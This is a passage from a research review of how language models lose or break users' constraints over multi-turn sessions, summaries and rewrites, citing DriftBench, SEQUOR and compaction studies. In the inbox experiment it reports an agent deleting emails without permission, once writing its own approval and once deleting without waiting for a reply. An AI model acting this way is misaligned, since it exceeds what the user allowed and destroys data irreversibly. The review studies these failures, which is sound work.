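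Wording also mattered in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a study of instructions about how to carry out a task. Under the default wording, six models agreed to the instructions in at least 90% of sessions but followed them in none of the 60. The instruction's framing explained 35.8% of the variance in the results, and its position explained 8.9%. *The Compliance Gap* also argues that such a gap is inevitable when training feedback is based only on the text a model writes. That argument applies poorly to research proposals. Text alone may not show whether a model followed a procedure, but a proposal's budget and sample size are in the text, so a trainer could reward or penalise them.

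### Deference to the latest request

A model that gives too much weight to the latest message might prioritize "add one more component" over a budget cap from five turns earlier. The DriftBench results fit this explanation, since Flash-Lite's adherence fell at the first request for improvement.

Kruthof argues against this explanation, reasoning that deference should affect every model equally. All seven models received identical requests, but their knows-but-violates rates differed widely. The argument assumes that all models are equally deferential, and there is good evidence that they aren't.

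In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of instructions that can't both be followed, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction in the standing prompt and the other in the user's message. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the standing prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

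That is about as wide as the spread in DriftBench under Opus. We would therefore expect models to differ on identical prompts if some defer to the user much more than others. Kruthof's argument rules out deference as an explanation only if all models defer equally. He accepts elsewhere in the paper that adaptation to the latest turn may account for part of the effect.

The two experiments differ in important ways. A model can't answer in JSON and in plain prose at once, but it can usually make a proposal more novel without exceeding its budget. In DriftBench, the user also supplied both the brief and the later requests, and only the instruction to protect the brief was in the standing prompt. Deference would have to work less directly there, for example by leading a model to add a survey that the budget can't cover. Deference also can't explain the measles session, where the population floor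 was wrong before the user asked for any improvement.

A better test would measure how deferential each model is and check whether that predicts its DriftBench rate. It would also help to change the suspected cause directly, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that nearly always sided with the user. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations just before it began to answer was 97% accurate at predicting which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% when predicting from the type of conflict and the wording alone. The researchers then altered those activations while the model was writing, which raised compliance with the standing prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts. This is causal evidence about how one model settles conflicts over format and style, and DriftBench has nothing comparable for research proposals.

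### A preference for impressive designs

Models might also break requirements because they tend to produce designs that look sophisticated. Extra datasets, robustness tests and mechanisms make a proposal look stronger, but each one requires more money, time or participants. If this were the cause, the proposals that grew most should also break the most requirements.

Models whose proposals gained more complexity under pressure also tended to have higher knows-but-violates rates, as judged by Opus. The two OpenAI models were lowest on both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen came next, and Flash-Lite, Sonnet and Llama were highest. But these are only seven models, and the same judge scored both measures. More capable models may simply be better both at keeping designs small and at following constraints.

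The link between rising complexity and falling adherence is much weaker within a session. GPT-5.4's proposals grew more complex under pressure with hardly any loss of adherence. In the neutral sessions, where the models weren't asked to improve anything, complexity rose by an average of 0.71 points between turns 1 and 5 across GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite, and adherence didn't fall.

The remaining, narrower possibility is that some models handle the trade-off badly when a user explicitly asks for a stronger design. DriftBench can't separate this from deference to the user, because the user requests the same things that a model that tends toward impressive designs would add anyway.

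### Early errors carried forward

A mistake on turn 1 can remain until the end, as the wrong population floor did in the measles session. This could also explain why Flash-Lite's adherence stayed low after turn 2, since nothing in particular prompts a model to revisit a flaw in the draft it is revising.

Carrying faults forward from one draft to the next can't explain how they arise, though. The share of Flash-Lite's drafts that fell short nearly doubled at turn 2, so many drafts gained a new fault when the user first asked for improvements. It seems more plausible that some faults are there from the start, more appear after the first request, and later drafts keep both.

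Kruthof also offers some evidence that faults persist. In a separate set of sessions, an automated monitor checked the hard constraints after each of the first five turns. It flagged a constraint 52.9% of the time if it had flagged it on the previous turn, and 28.8% of the time if it had not. But some constraints are harder to meet than others, and a hard one could attract repeated flags even if the model wrote each draft from scratch. To test whether faults carry over from earlier drafts, a researcher could correct the draft after turn 1 in half of the sessions and compare the final proposals.

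### Does drift settle at a stable level?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's drift from its instructions settles at a stable level rather than growing with every turn. This account of how drift develops over time is compatible with any of the causes above.

They measured drift as the difference between a model's probabilities for each next word and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays on task. In one experiment, small open models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns in exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers with fixed goals in retail and airline conversations. In both, the difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

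To explain this, Dongre and colleagues proposed that something pulls a model back whenever it drifts too far. They fitted the equation

change in D = a + b × D

where D is the current difference from GPT-4.1. If b is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and the expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates were a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8.

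The results support the claim that D had no upward trend over about eight turns, but the fit doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. If D were random noise around a constant, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and the fitted b would be close to −1, just as it was for this model.

The estimates with reminders are also shaky. When the user repeated the goal, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44, which taken literally means that each deviation leads to one about 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction. The model would then swing more and more widely and never settle at 17.6.

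DriftBench supports part of this account. Turn 2 accounted for 88% of the total decline in Flash-Lite's adherence by turn 5. But its proposals kept getting more complex, so one aspect of a proposal can stabilise while another continues to drift. Adherence can also stabilise at a low level, as Flash-Lite's did, with most of its drafts falling short of the brief.

### Which requirements suffer most?

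Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 sort DriftBench's 234 hard constraints into eight types. The table shows how often a judge marked each type as stretched or violated in the five commercial models' proposals.

| Type of constraint | Number of constraints | Not satisfied, all conditions | Not satisfied, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | 7 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
| Count or scope limit | 7 | 9.6% | 15.7% |
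| Data source | 16 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Sample floor | 35 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Design requirement | 71 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Method requirement | 56 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Duration window | 17 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Prohibition | 25 | 2.5% | 3.6% |

Models followed resource limits least well, perhaps because nearly every addition to a study uses resources, so a model has to keep checking the total. A rule about the data source concerns only one decision. Some proposals also claimed to be within budget without giving a breakdown, so a judge could not confirm this.

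The ranking is tentative, however. Nobody checked Opus's labels against a second reader's, and GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet's proposals while the more lenient Opus judged the rest. The judges assessed only seven resource limits, repeatedly across different proposals, so another seven might have given a quite different rate. Kruthof also found no clear evidence that pressure affects some types more than others, so the table mostly shows which constraints models handle badly in general.

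DriftBench's 2.5% violation rate for prohibitions covers 25 hard constraints that forbid something. It leaves out the three to five banned moves that each brief lists separately, so it isn't the rate for all the bans in the briefs.

### Do prohibitions fade in longer conversations?

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (April 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that prohibitions weaken as a conversation goes on while requirements to include something hold. In the experiment, a model investigated a fault in a web application. On turn 2 it read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers. On a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against each rule.

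The table shows the share of reports that followed each rule in conversations with nothing added to lengthen them. It covers the four models for which Gamage recorded the rules separately. The first figure is for reports on turn 5 and the second is for reports on turn 25. Each figure is based on 30 conversations.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
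| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
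| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. As conversations grew longer, Mistral and Qwen got much worse at following the ban on bullet points, and Mistral also used code blocks more often, but most of the other bans held. Qwen often left out the audit marker at every conversation length, although including it was a requirement rather than a ban. Nemotron got better at following the requirements as conversations grew longer, and Gemma followed every rule throughout.

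Gamage suggests that the rules lose influence as more text separates them from the current turn, but did not measure the models' attention directly. Another possibility is that a model copies its own earlier answers. Each answer that begins with a status label gives the model an example to follow, but an answer without bullet points contains nothing obvious to copy. Once a bullet point appears, the model can copy that too, which would be another case of an early error carried forward. Gamage's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

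Gamage's results don't really conflict with DriftBench's. DriftBench measured how often models broke prohibitions on a study's content within six turns, while Gamage compared compliance with formatting prohibitions in shorter and longer conversations. DriftBench also required a constraint checklist at the end of every answer, so the model kept repeating its prohibitions, whereas Gamage's models didn't have to mention theirs again.

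Length can't account for the whole difference, because on turn 5 Mistral broke the ban on bullet points in 27% of reports and Qwen in 40%, while no report broke any of the other bans. The models may break this ban more often because they readily use bullet points in detailed reports. A ban is harder to keep when the model has to depart from its usual habit each time than when it wouldn't have done the banned thing anyway.

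*Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, offers some support for this. Players have to describe a word without using the terms most closely associated with it, and when the models succeeded in avoiding those terms, their descriptions became less informative. The equivalent in a research brief would be a ban on the method a model would normally recommend, such as machine learning in a study about prediction. Neither DriftBench nor Gamage tested whether models break such bans more often.

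Different models also violated different kinds of instruction in *MultiVerse* (2026), a November benchmark of practical tasks for AI agents, so the order of the types in DriftBench may not hold for a model it didn't test. In MultiVerse, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the result and the final response but violated an instruction about how to behave. The benchmark added those instructions to make solvable tasks harder, so the share is weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

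## What changes when requirements arrive piecemeal or the conversation runs to dozens of turns?

In DriftBench, the model received the whole brief in the first message, and the session ended after six turns. A researcher may instead remember the minimum sample size on turn 3, hear about the funder's budget cap a day later, and still be revising on turn 40. Late requirements and long sessions probably both make it harder for the model to keep to the brief. Models do much worse at a task when its requirements arrive over several turns, and they follow standing instructions less often late in a 50-turn conversation than at the start. But the experiments that found this used tasks such as programming and maths, or rules about style, and nobody seems to have repeated them with research briefs.

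### One task, revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on the same 600 tasks, giving the instructions for each task both all at once and in pieces. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) later named the study one of its outstanding papers.

One of the tasks is to work out how long Jay needs to build up a supply of 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then supplies at most one more fact per turn. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer.

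Each task came in three forms: the original wording, a single message listing all the pieces as bullet points, and the pieces spread over several turns. The bullet-point version tests whether splitting the task loses information. Splitting seems to lose very little, since models scored 95.1% as high on the list as on the original. When the pieces arrived over several turns, the average score was 39% lower than with the original wording. At that rate, a model that normally solves 90 tasks out of 100 would solve about 55.

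The drop is more striking because the split version gave models extra chances. The conversation continued after a wrong answer and ended as soon as the model gave a right one, while a model given everything at once had one attempt.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each form to find out whether the models had lost ability or only reliability. They measured ability, which they call *aptitude*, by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and *unreliability* by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that the models mostly became less reliable.

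This conclusion partly depends on the definitions. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in only two of ten runs still gets full marks for aptitude, because its 90th-percentile score is a pass. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. Still, a researcher can conclude from the result that a failed conversation doesn't show the model is incapable of the task, and that a second attempt may well succeed.

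Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to early answers. Models guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too soon, and then kept relying on it after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. They also gave too little weight to the middle turns. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as a task was split into two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference.

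Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, neither model translated it noticeably worse, presumably because each sentence can be translated almost independently. Laban and colleagues suggest that models struggle when they have to generate something, the task has several requirements, and each new requirement changes the whole solution. Research proposals seem to fit this description. Raising the minimum sample size, for example, affects recruitment, the budget and perhaps the design. However, the study didn't test open-ended work, where a model has more ways to accommodate a late requirement.

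### Repeating the earlier pieces

Laban and colleagues also used four of the six task types to test whether repetition helps. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces on every turn, and in another, repeated everything once in a final message. The table gives the average scores.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
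| All at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, repeating the earlier ones every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, then everything in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition helped, but it didn't restore the original scores. In the last row, the final message contained the same list as in the second row, but the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when that list came at the end of a conversation than when it came at the beginning of a new one. The earlier conversation, which included the models' own premature answers, must have lowered their scores.

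Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation, and suggest asking the model to write that message. This is risky for a research brief, because if the model wrote 1,000 where the researcher said 10,000, the error would carry over into the new session. The researcher should check the model's list against the original requirements before starting the new conversation.

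### Lost reliability or misread intentions?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but dispute the explanation. They consider it reasonable for a model to answer early, because developers train models to be helpful and users expect a provisional answer. They attribute the drop to the model guessing what an average user would want and then misreading what the actual user says next. For instance, it may take new information as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction.

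They repeated four kinds of task with newer models and put the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score still fell from above 90% to 48.5%. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model, the *mediator*, which reads the conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows a short set of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 rose to 72.6% and DeepSeek to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a memory tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user. The researchers infer that the models had the facts but misinterpreted how the user wanted to apply them.

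The experiment supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention, and that larger models and better training therefore can't close the gap on their own. But the user has revealed every piece by the last turn, and the models Laban and colleagues tested did well when given the same pieces in a list. Besides clarifying, the mediator follows a rule to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which removes the model's earlier wrong answers. We would therefore expect the mediator to help if those answers were the problem.

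Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide stronger evidence that training can help. They first trained small open models on conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it has everything it needs. They then gave one copy of each model all the pieces of a request in a single message and gave another copy the same pieces over several turns. They trained the second copy to bring its probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the first copy's.

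Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on maths problems delivered in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% the untrained model scored with everything in one message. Across five models, training brought piecemeal scores to between 92% and 100% of the single-message level. However, the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower after training when it received all the pieces in one list.

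A researcher who uses a commercial model can't apply this training. Chen and colleagues also tried two simpler substitutes, instructing the models to wait until they had all the information and having a judge decide whether they were ready to answer, but these helped only slightly or made the results worse. Larger current models may respond better to such an instruction, but the experiment covered only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The simulated user was also cooperative and, apart from one small side test, never corrected earlier information.

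### Following rules for 50 turns

These experiments end once one task has been fully revealed, but a requirement in a research brief also has to hold through every later revision. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each.

In each conversation, a simulated person asks a series of questions about their day, and every answer has to follow the rules currently in force. The researchers took the rules from real chat logs, such as avoiding pronouns, including rhymes or writing in a Shakespearean style. They left out rules that models usually follow without being told. A language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it satisfied every rule in force on that turn.

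The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct answers fell between turn 1 and turn 50, averaged over 11 models. All of them have downloadable weights except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did best overall.

| How the user gives the rules | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 | 11 |
| Three rules together at the start | 38 | 24 |
| One rule, replaced every 10 turns | 23 | 12 |
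| One rule, with others added later, up to three | 63 | 40 |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

The 63-point fall exaggerates the effect of adding rules over time. The conversation starts with one rule and ends with three, so a model could do worse at the end simply because it has more rules to follow. It is fairer to compare conversations on the same turn, with three rules in force in each. In that comparison, models did worse when the user had added the rules one at a time than when the user had given all three at the start. So giving rules one at a time still seems to make them harder to follow.

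When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, even on turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. But accuracy fell about as far in the nine turns after the last replacement as it did over the whole conversation when a single rule stayed in force. Canaverde and colleagues don't establish why, but the model may be imitating its earlier answers, which followed a different rule.

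Some of the decline could be real forgetting, because a few models filled their context windows and the software then dropped the oldest messages, which could include a rule from turn 1. Dropped messages can't explain the results for the random mixture, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns. They are also unlikely to explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens or fewer in a window of over a million.

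Unlike these style rules, which apply afresh to each answer, a correct sample floor can carry over from one draft to the next without further effort. But a later addition to the study can push it over budget, a risk with no obvious parallel in a rule about rhymes. Results on one kind of test may reveal little about results on the other. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the best model in *SEQUOR* but had one of the highest knows-but-violates rates in DriftBench.

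### One constraint in a longer dialogue

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, the October 2026 study in which GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones despite a $50 limit, includes constraints closer to those in a research brief. Each conversation sets one lasting constraint, such as a numerical limit, a format or a conditional rule, and the user then asks related questions without repeating it. The main measure, *strict joint retention*, is the share of answers that both fulfill the user's latest request and respect the constraint.

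Over the first 12 turns, retention ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 94.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4%. The average barely changed, from 90.9% on turn 3 to 90.0% on turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 64% on turn 3, so most of its low retention was there from the start.

Longer conversations produced mixed results. In a pilot with three models, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0% on turn 12 to 82.5% on turn 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 54.0% to 32.5%. A second test left out Gemini and scored only whether answers respected the constraint. Its six models averaged 94.4% on turn 12 and 90.3% on turn 50, which is three more failures out of 72 answers. All five failures on numerical constraints at turn 50 involved counting something in the answer, and the models could still restate each of those constraints.

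The main test also found that the model could restate the constraint it had broken in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), which agrees with DriftBench. However, a smaller check makes that figure less certain. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, and in the main test it could restate the constraint in 43 of them. In the smaller check, it did so in none of ten cases, and Sonnet did so in one.

The study also tested what happens when a user withdraws or updates a constraint. Working from the conversation alone, models followed the old constraint in one of 35 cases. When the experimenters added a reminder that still contained the old constraint, models followed it in 26. With an up-to-date reminder, they never followed the old constraint. A standing list of requirements can therefore do harm if nobody updates it.

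Other tests suggest that models handle changes less well than one failure in 35 implies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat withdrawn content as if it still applied. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times. Grok 4.5 made a different mistake in the same benchmark. It retained the detail that the user had a cat and recognized lilies as toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats.

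### Scores for the newest models

Newer models are clearly better at multi-turn conversations. One of the main tests is MultiChallenge, which requires models to retain instructions, use details from earlier turns, stay consistent and edit successive versions of a text. When the benchmark appeared, the best model scored 41.4%, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. In March 2026, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* put Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.67%. On the current Scale Labs leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 81.95%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70%, though their margins of error overlap.

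The earliest score isn't fully comparable with the others because *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) introduced a new judge and revised about 54 tasks. The rise since March is still large. But even the leading model fails almost one task in five, and the conversations are far shorter than 50 turns.

*ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools during a dialogue, also found lower scores on later requests. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in that comparison, scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. For every model, most of the drop came at the first follow-up, much as Flash-Lite's adherence in DriftBench fell at the first request for improvement. But the judge in *ToolTurns* wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down some answers that correctly reused them.

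None of these benchmarks shows how GPT-6.1 Sol or its competitors would do if a researcher supplied a brief in pieces. No one seems to have published results for these models on *SEQUOR* or on Laban and colleagues' tasks.

### Should a researcher give the brief whole?

Putting the objective, hard constraints, success criteria and banned moves in the first message takes a researcher little effort and probably helps, though this is an inference from other kinds of task. In those tasks, models did better when they received all the facts in one message, and they followed three style rules better when they received them together. A complete first message doesn't prevent every failure, since the models in DriftBench had the whole brief from the start and still produced many flawed proposals.

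Often, though, a researcher doesn't yet know all the requirements and may be using the conversation to discover them. It then seems sensible to explore the idea in one session, write the brief outside it, and start the proposal in a new one. Laban and colleagues' results support starting fresh, because a complete list of requirements worked better in a new conversation than at the end of an old one. They didn't test this on proposals, and a new session also discards useful discussion that the researcher hasn't written down.

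The same reasoning applies when a requirement changes late. Suppose the funder cuts the budget cap from $50,000 to $40,000 on turn 12. The researcher could correct the brief and start again with it and any parts of the draft that still comply. If restarting is impractical, the researcher should tell the model that $40,000 replaces the old cap and update any standing list of requirements at the same time. The *SEQUOR* results suggest that the model will probably follow the new cap at first but may not keep doing so over the next ten turns.

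## What is lost when the session is summarised or the draft is rewritten?

Models in DriftBench broke requirements that were still in the context window, but summarising a long session can remove a requirement from the window entirely. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept only 17% of users' standing constraints on average, with a range of 0% to 98% depending on the model, the summarising instructions and the kind of session. When a model rewrites a draft, it can also change parts it wasn't asked to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models edited documents 20 times in a row, and the three best models lost about 25% of the content on average.

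### How compaction works

*Compaction* replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary to free space in the context window. The software that runs the session starts it when the conversation fills a set share of the window, usually 90% to 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. With a 200,000-token window and a 90% threshold, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens. The software asks a model to write the summary, then discards the original messages, although some systems keep the last few word for word.

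A researcher who only exchanges a few drafts with a model is unlikely to trigger compaction, since even DriftBench's longest conversation used only a small part of the context window. Compaction is more likely when the model also searches the literature, because everything it reads takes up space. In the research sessions that Wang and colleagues used, a single question led to about 300 turns of searching and reading and about 100,000 tokens of text.

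The summaries of such sessions averaged only about 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of session, and had to cover the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. One of the two summarising prompts in the study, Anthropic's default, calls for anything that would help the model continue the task and doesn't mention constraints. A model doesn't need the budget cap to write the next part of a proposal, so it might leave the cap out of the summary.

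If the summary leaves out the minimum sample size, the model loses access to that constraint unless the software saved the original messages where the model can read them. Without that access, "forgetting" is an accurate description, and asking the model to restate the brief would probably reveal the loss. The researcher may not think to ask, because the brief may still be visible to them further up the chat.

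### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues first tested compaction on an email task. They based the task on an incident reported in February 2026, in which an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

In the experiment, the user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens and compaction started at 100,000, so the agent couldn't read them all before compaction. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the first compaction and continued each one five times, using a different message each time, such as "Continue." or "Keep working." None of the messages gave permission to delete anything.

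The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 of the 100 sessions that continued afterwards. In one of those sessions, the summary had recorded the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional emails and spam. When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but deleted emails without waiting for the answer.

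Compaction may not have caused the rise from 0 to 30, because no group of sessions continued to the same point without it, and an agent that has read most of an inbox may be more likely to act. Comparing the sessions after compaction is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the constraint (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). These sessions share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the missing constraint accounts for most of the deletions.

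### Measuring what survives a summary

For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as "use the primary source" when citing something. They added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 sessions of an agent using software tools, and 50 research sessions. They then used various *compactors*, methods of shortening a session, to reduce each session to a summary or an extract.

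The first measure, *retention*, is the share of constraints that a reader could still recover as instructions from the shortened text. GPT-5.4 judged each case, and a human reader who checked 50 of them agreed every time.

The second measure, *compliance*, tests behaviour. A model receives the shortened text and a question with two possible answers, only one of which respects the constraint. For the constraint on primary sources, the question was what Einstein thought about the incompleteness of quantum mechanics, and the model had to choose between citing his 1935 paper and a textbook.

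Compliance needs a baseline, because a model that has never seen the constraint still picks the right answer about half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated

effective retention = (C − B) / (U − B)

where C is compliance after compaction, B is compliance when the session never contained the constraint, and U is compliance when the constraint comes directly after the summary. For one compactor on the research sessions, C was 56.2%, B was 49.1% and U was 96.1%. Effective retention was therefore about 15%, even though the model gave the compliant answer more than half the time.

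The table shows retention for each compactor. "Pi" is a summarising prompt with a separate heading for constraints and preferences. OpenClaw, the agent in the email incident, uses this prompt.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
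| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The headline figure of 17% is the plain average of these 24 results, but it is not typical of any compactor, because the two GPT-5.4-mini rows average 50% and the other six average 6%. GPT-5.4-mini's sessions were also more than twice as long, which made its task harder in that respect.

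With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every constraint in the research sessions, so heavy loss is not inevitable. But those sessions contained only one or two user messages, which makes a constraint easy to spot. The chats contained about 257 user messages each. Wang and colleagues made them by joining about 130 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an instruction from the first conversation as expired. A proposal session has many user messages about one piece of work, so its retention rate is probably between those of the research sessions and the chats.

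Compaction also removed constraints that had already lost much of their influence. gpt-oss-120b gave the compliant answer 70.7% of the time when its context window held the full research session, including the constraint, compared with 49.1% without the constraint and about 96% with the constraint directly before the question. The constraint had therefore lost more than half of its effect before anything was summarised. A good summary might improve compliance by bringing an old requirement closer to the current request.

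### Longer sessions and earlier constraints lose more

Retention fell as sessions got longer. In the tool-use sessions, it was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and far lower at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less space for each part of a longer session.

Position mattered too. The table shows retention in the tool-use sessions for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt.

| Where the user stated the constraint | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
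|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end of the session. The model seems to give more weight to text near that instruction. Competition for space can't be the whole explanation, because a constraint in the last message survived equally well at both lengths.

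This complicates the case for putting the whole brief in the first message, because compaction is most likely to lose requirements stated there. Introducing the constraint with the words "This is an important constraint" helped only a little, raising retention for this compactor from 24% to 38%. Compacting earlier, while the session is still short, would preserve more each time, but a long session would then need more compactions.

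### Storing the constraints separately

A more reliable remedy is to record constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing constraint to a list. After compaction, the software added the whole list to the end of the summary. The list contained 93.7% of the constraints in the tool-use sessions, 95.1% in the research sessions and 90.3% in the chats. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

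Explicitly instructing the summariser to preserve every user constraint worked much less well. It raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The small model might not do as well with a research brief. Its instructions tell it to record a constraint only if it would still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to ignore instructions that concern only the current task. A $50,000 cap on one proposal would fail that test. The model also only adds to the list. Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing a constraint the user has withdrawn, so the list could become outdated and mislead the model that reads it.

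A researcher with a written brief doesn't need a model to build the list, because the brief already contains every hard constraint and banned move in the right words. The researcher can store the brief outside the conversation and correct it when something changes. The experiment supports adding the brief back after each compaction, though the 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment show that a model may still not follow it.

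### Why good task scores can hide the loss

Compaction loses many constraints, but in October 2026 Salle and colleagues found that models mostly don't do badly on long tasks. They gave AI agents three kinds of work: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without seeing its source code, and training a small language model. They varied how often compaction happened by setting the threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

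GPT-5.4 scored similarly at the lowest and highest compaction thresholds, even though it went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest and two at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also similar. On the paper reproductions, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only three papers and two programs, and the scores for training a model varied too much to support a conclusion, so it can't rule out a moderate effect on the stronger models.

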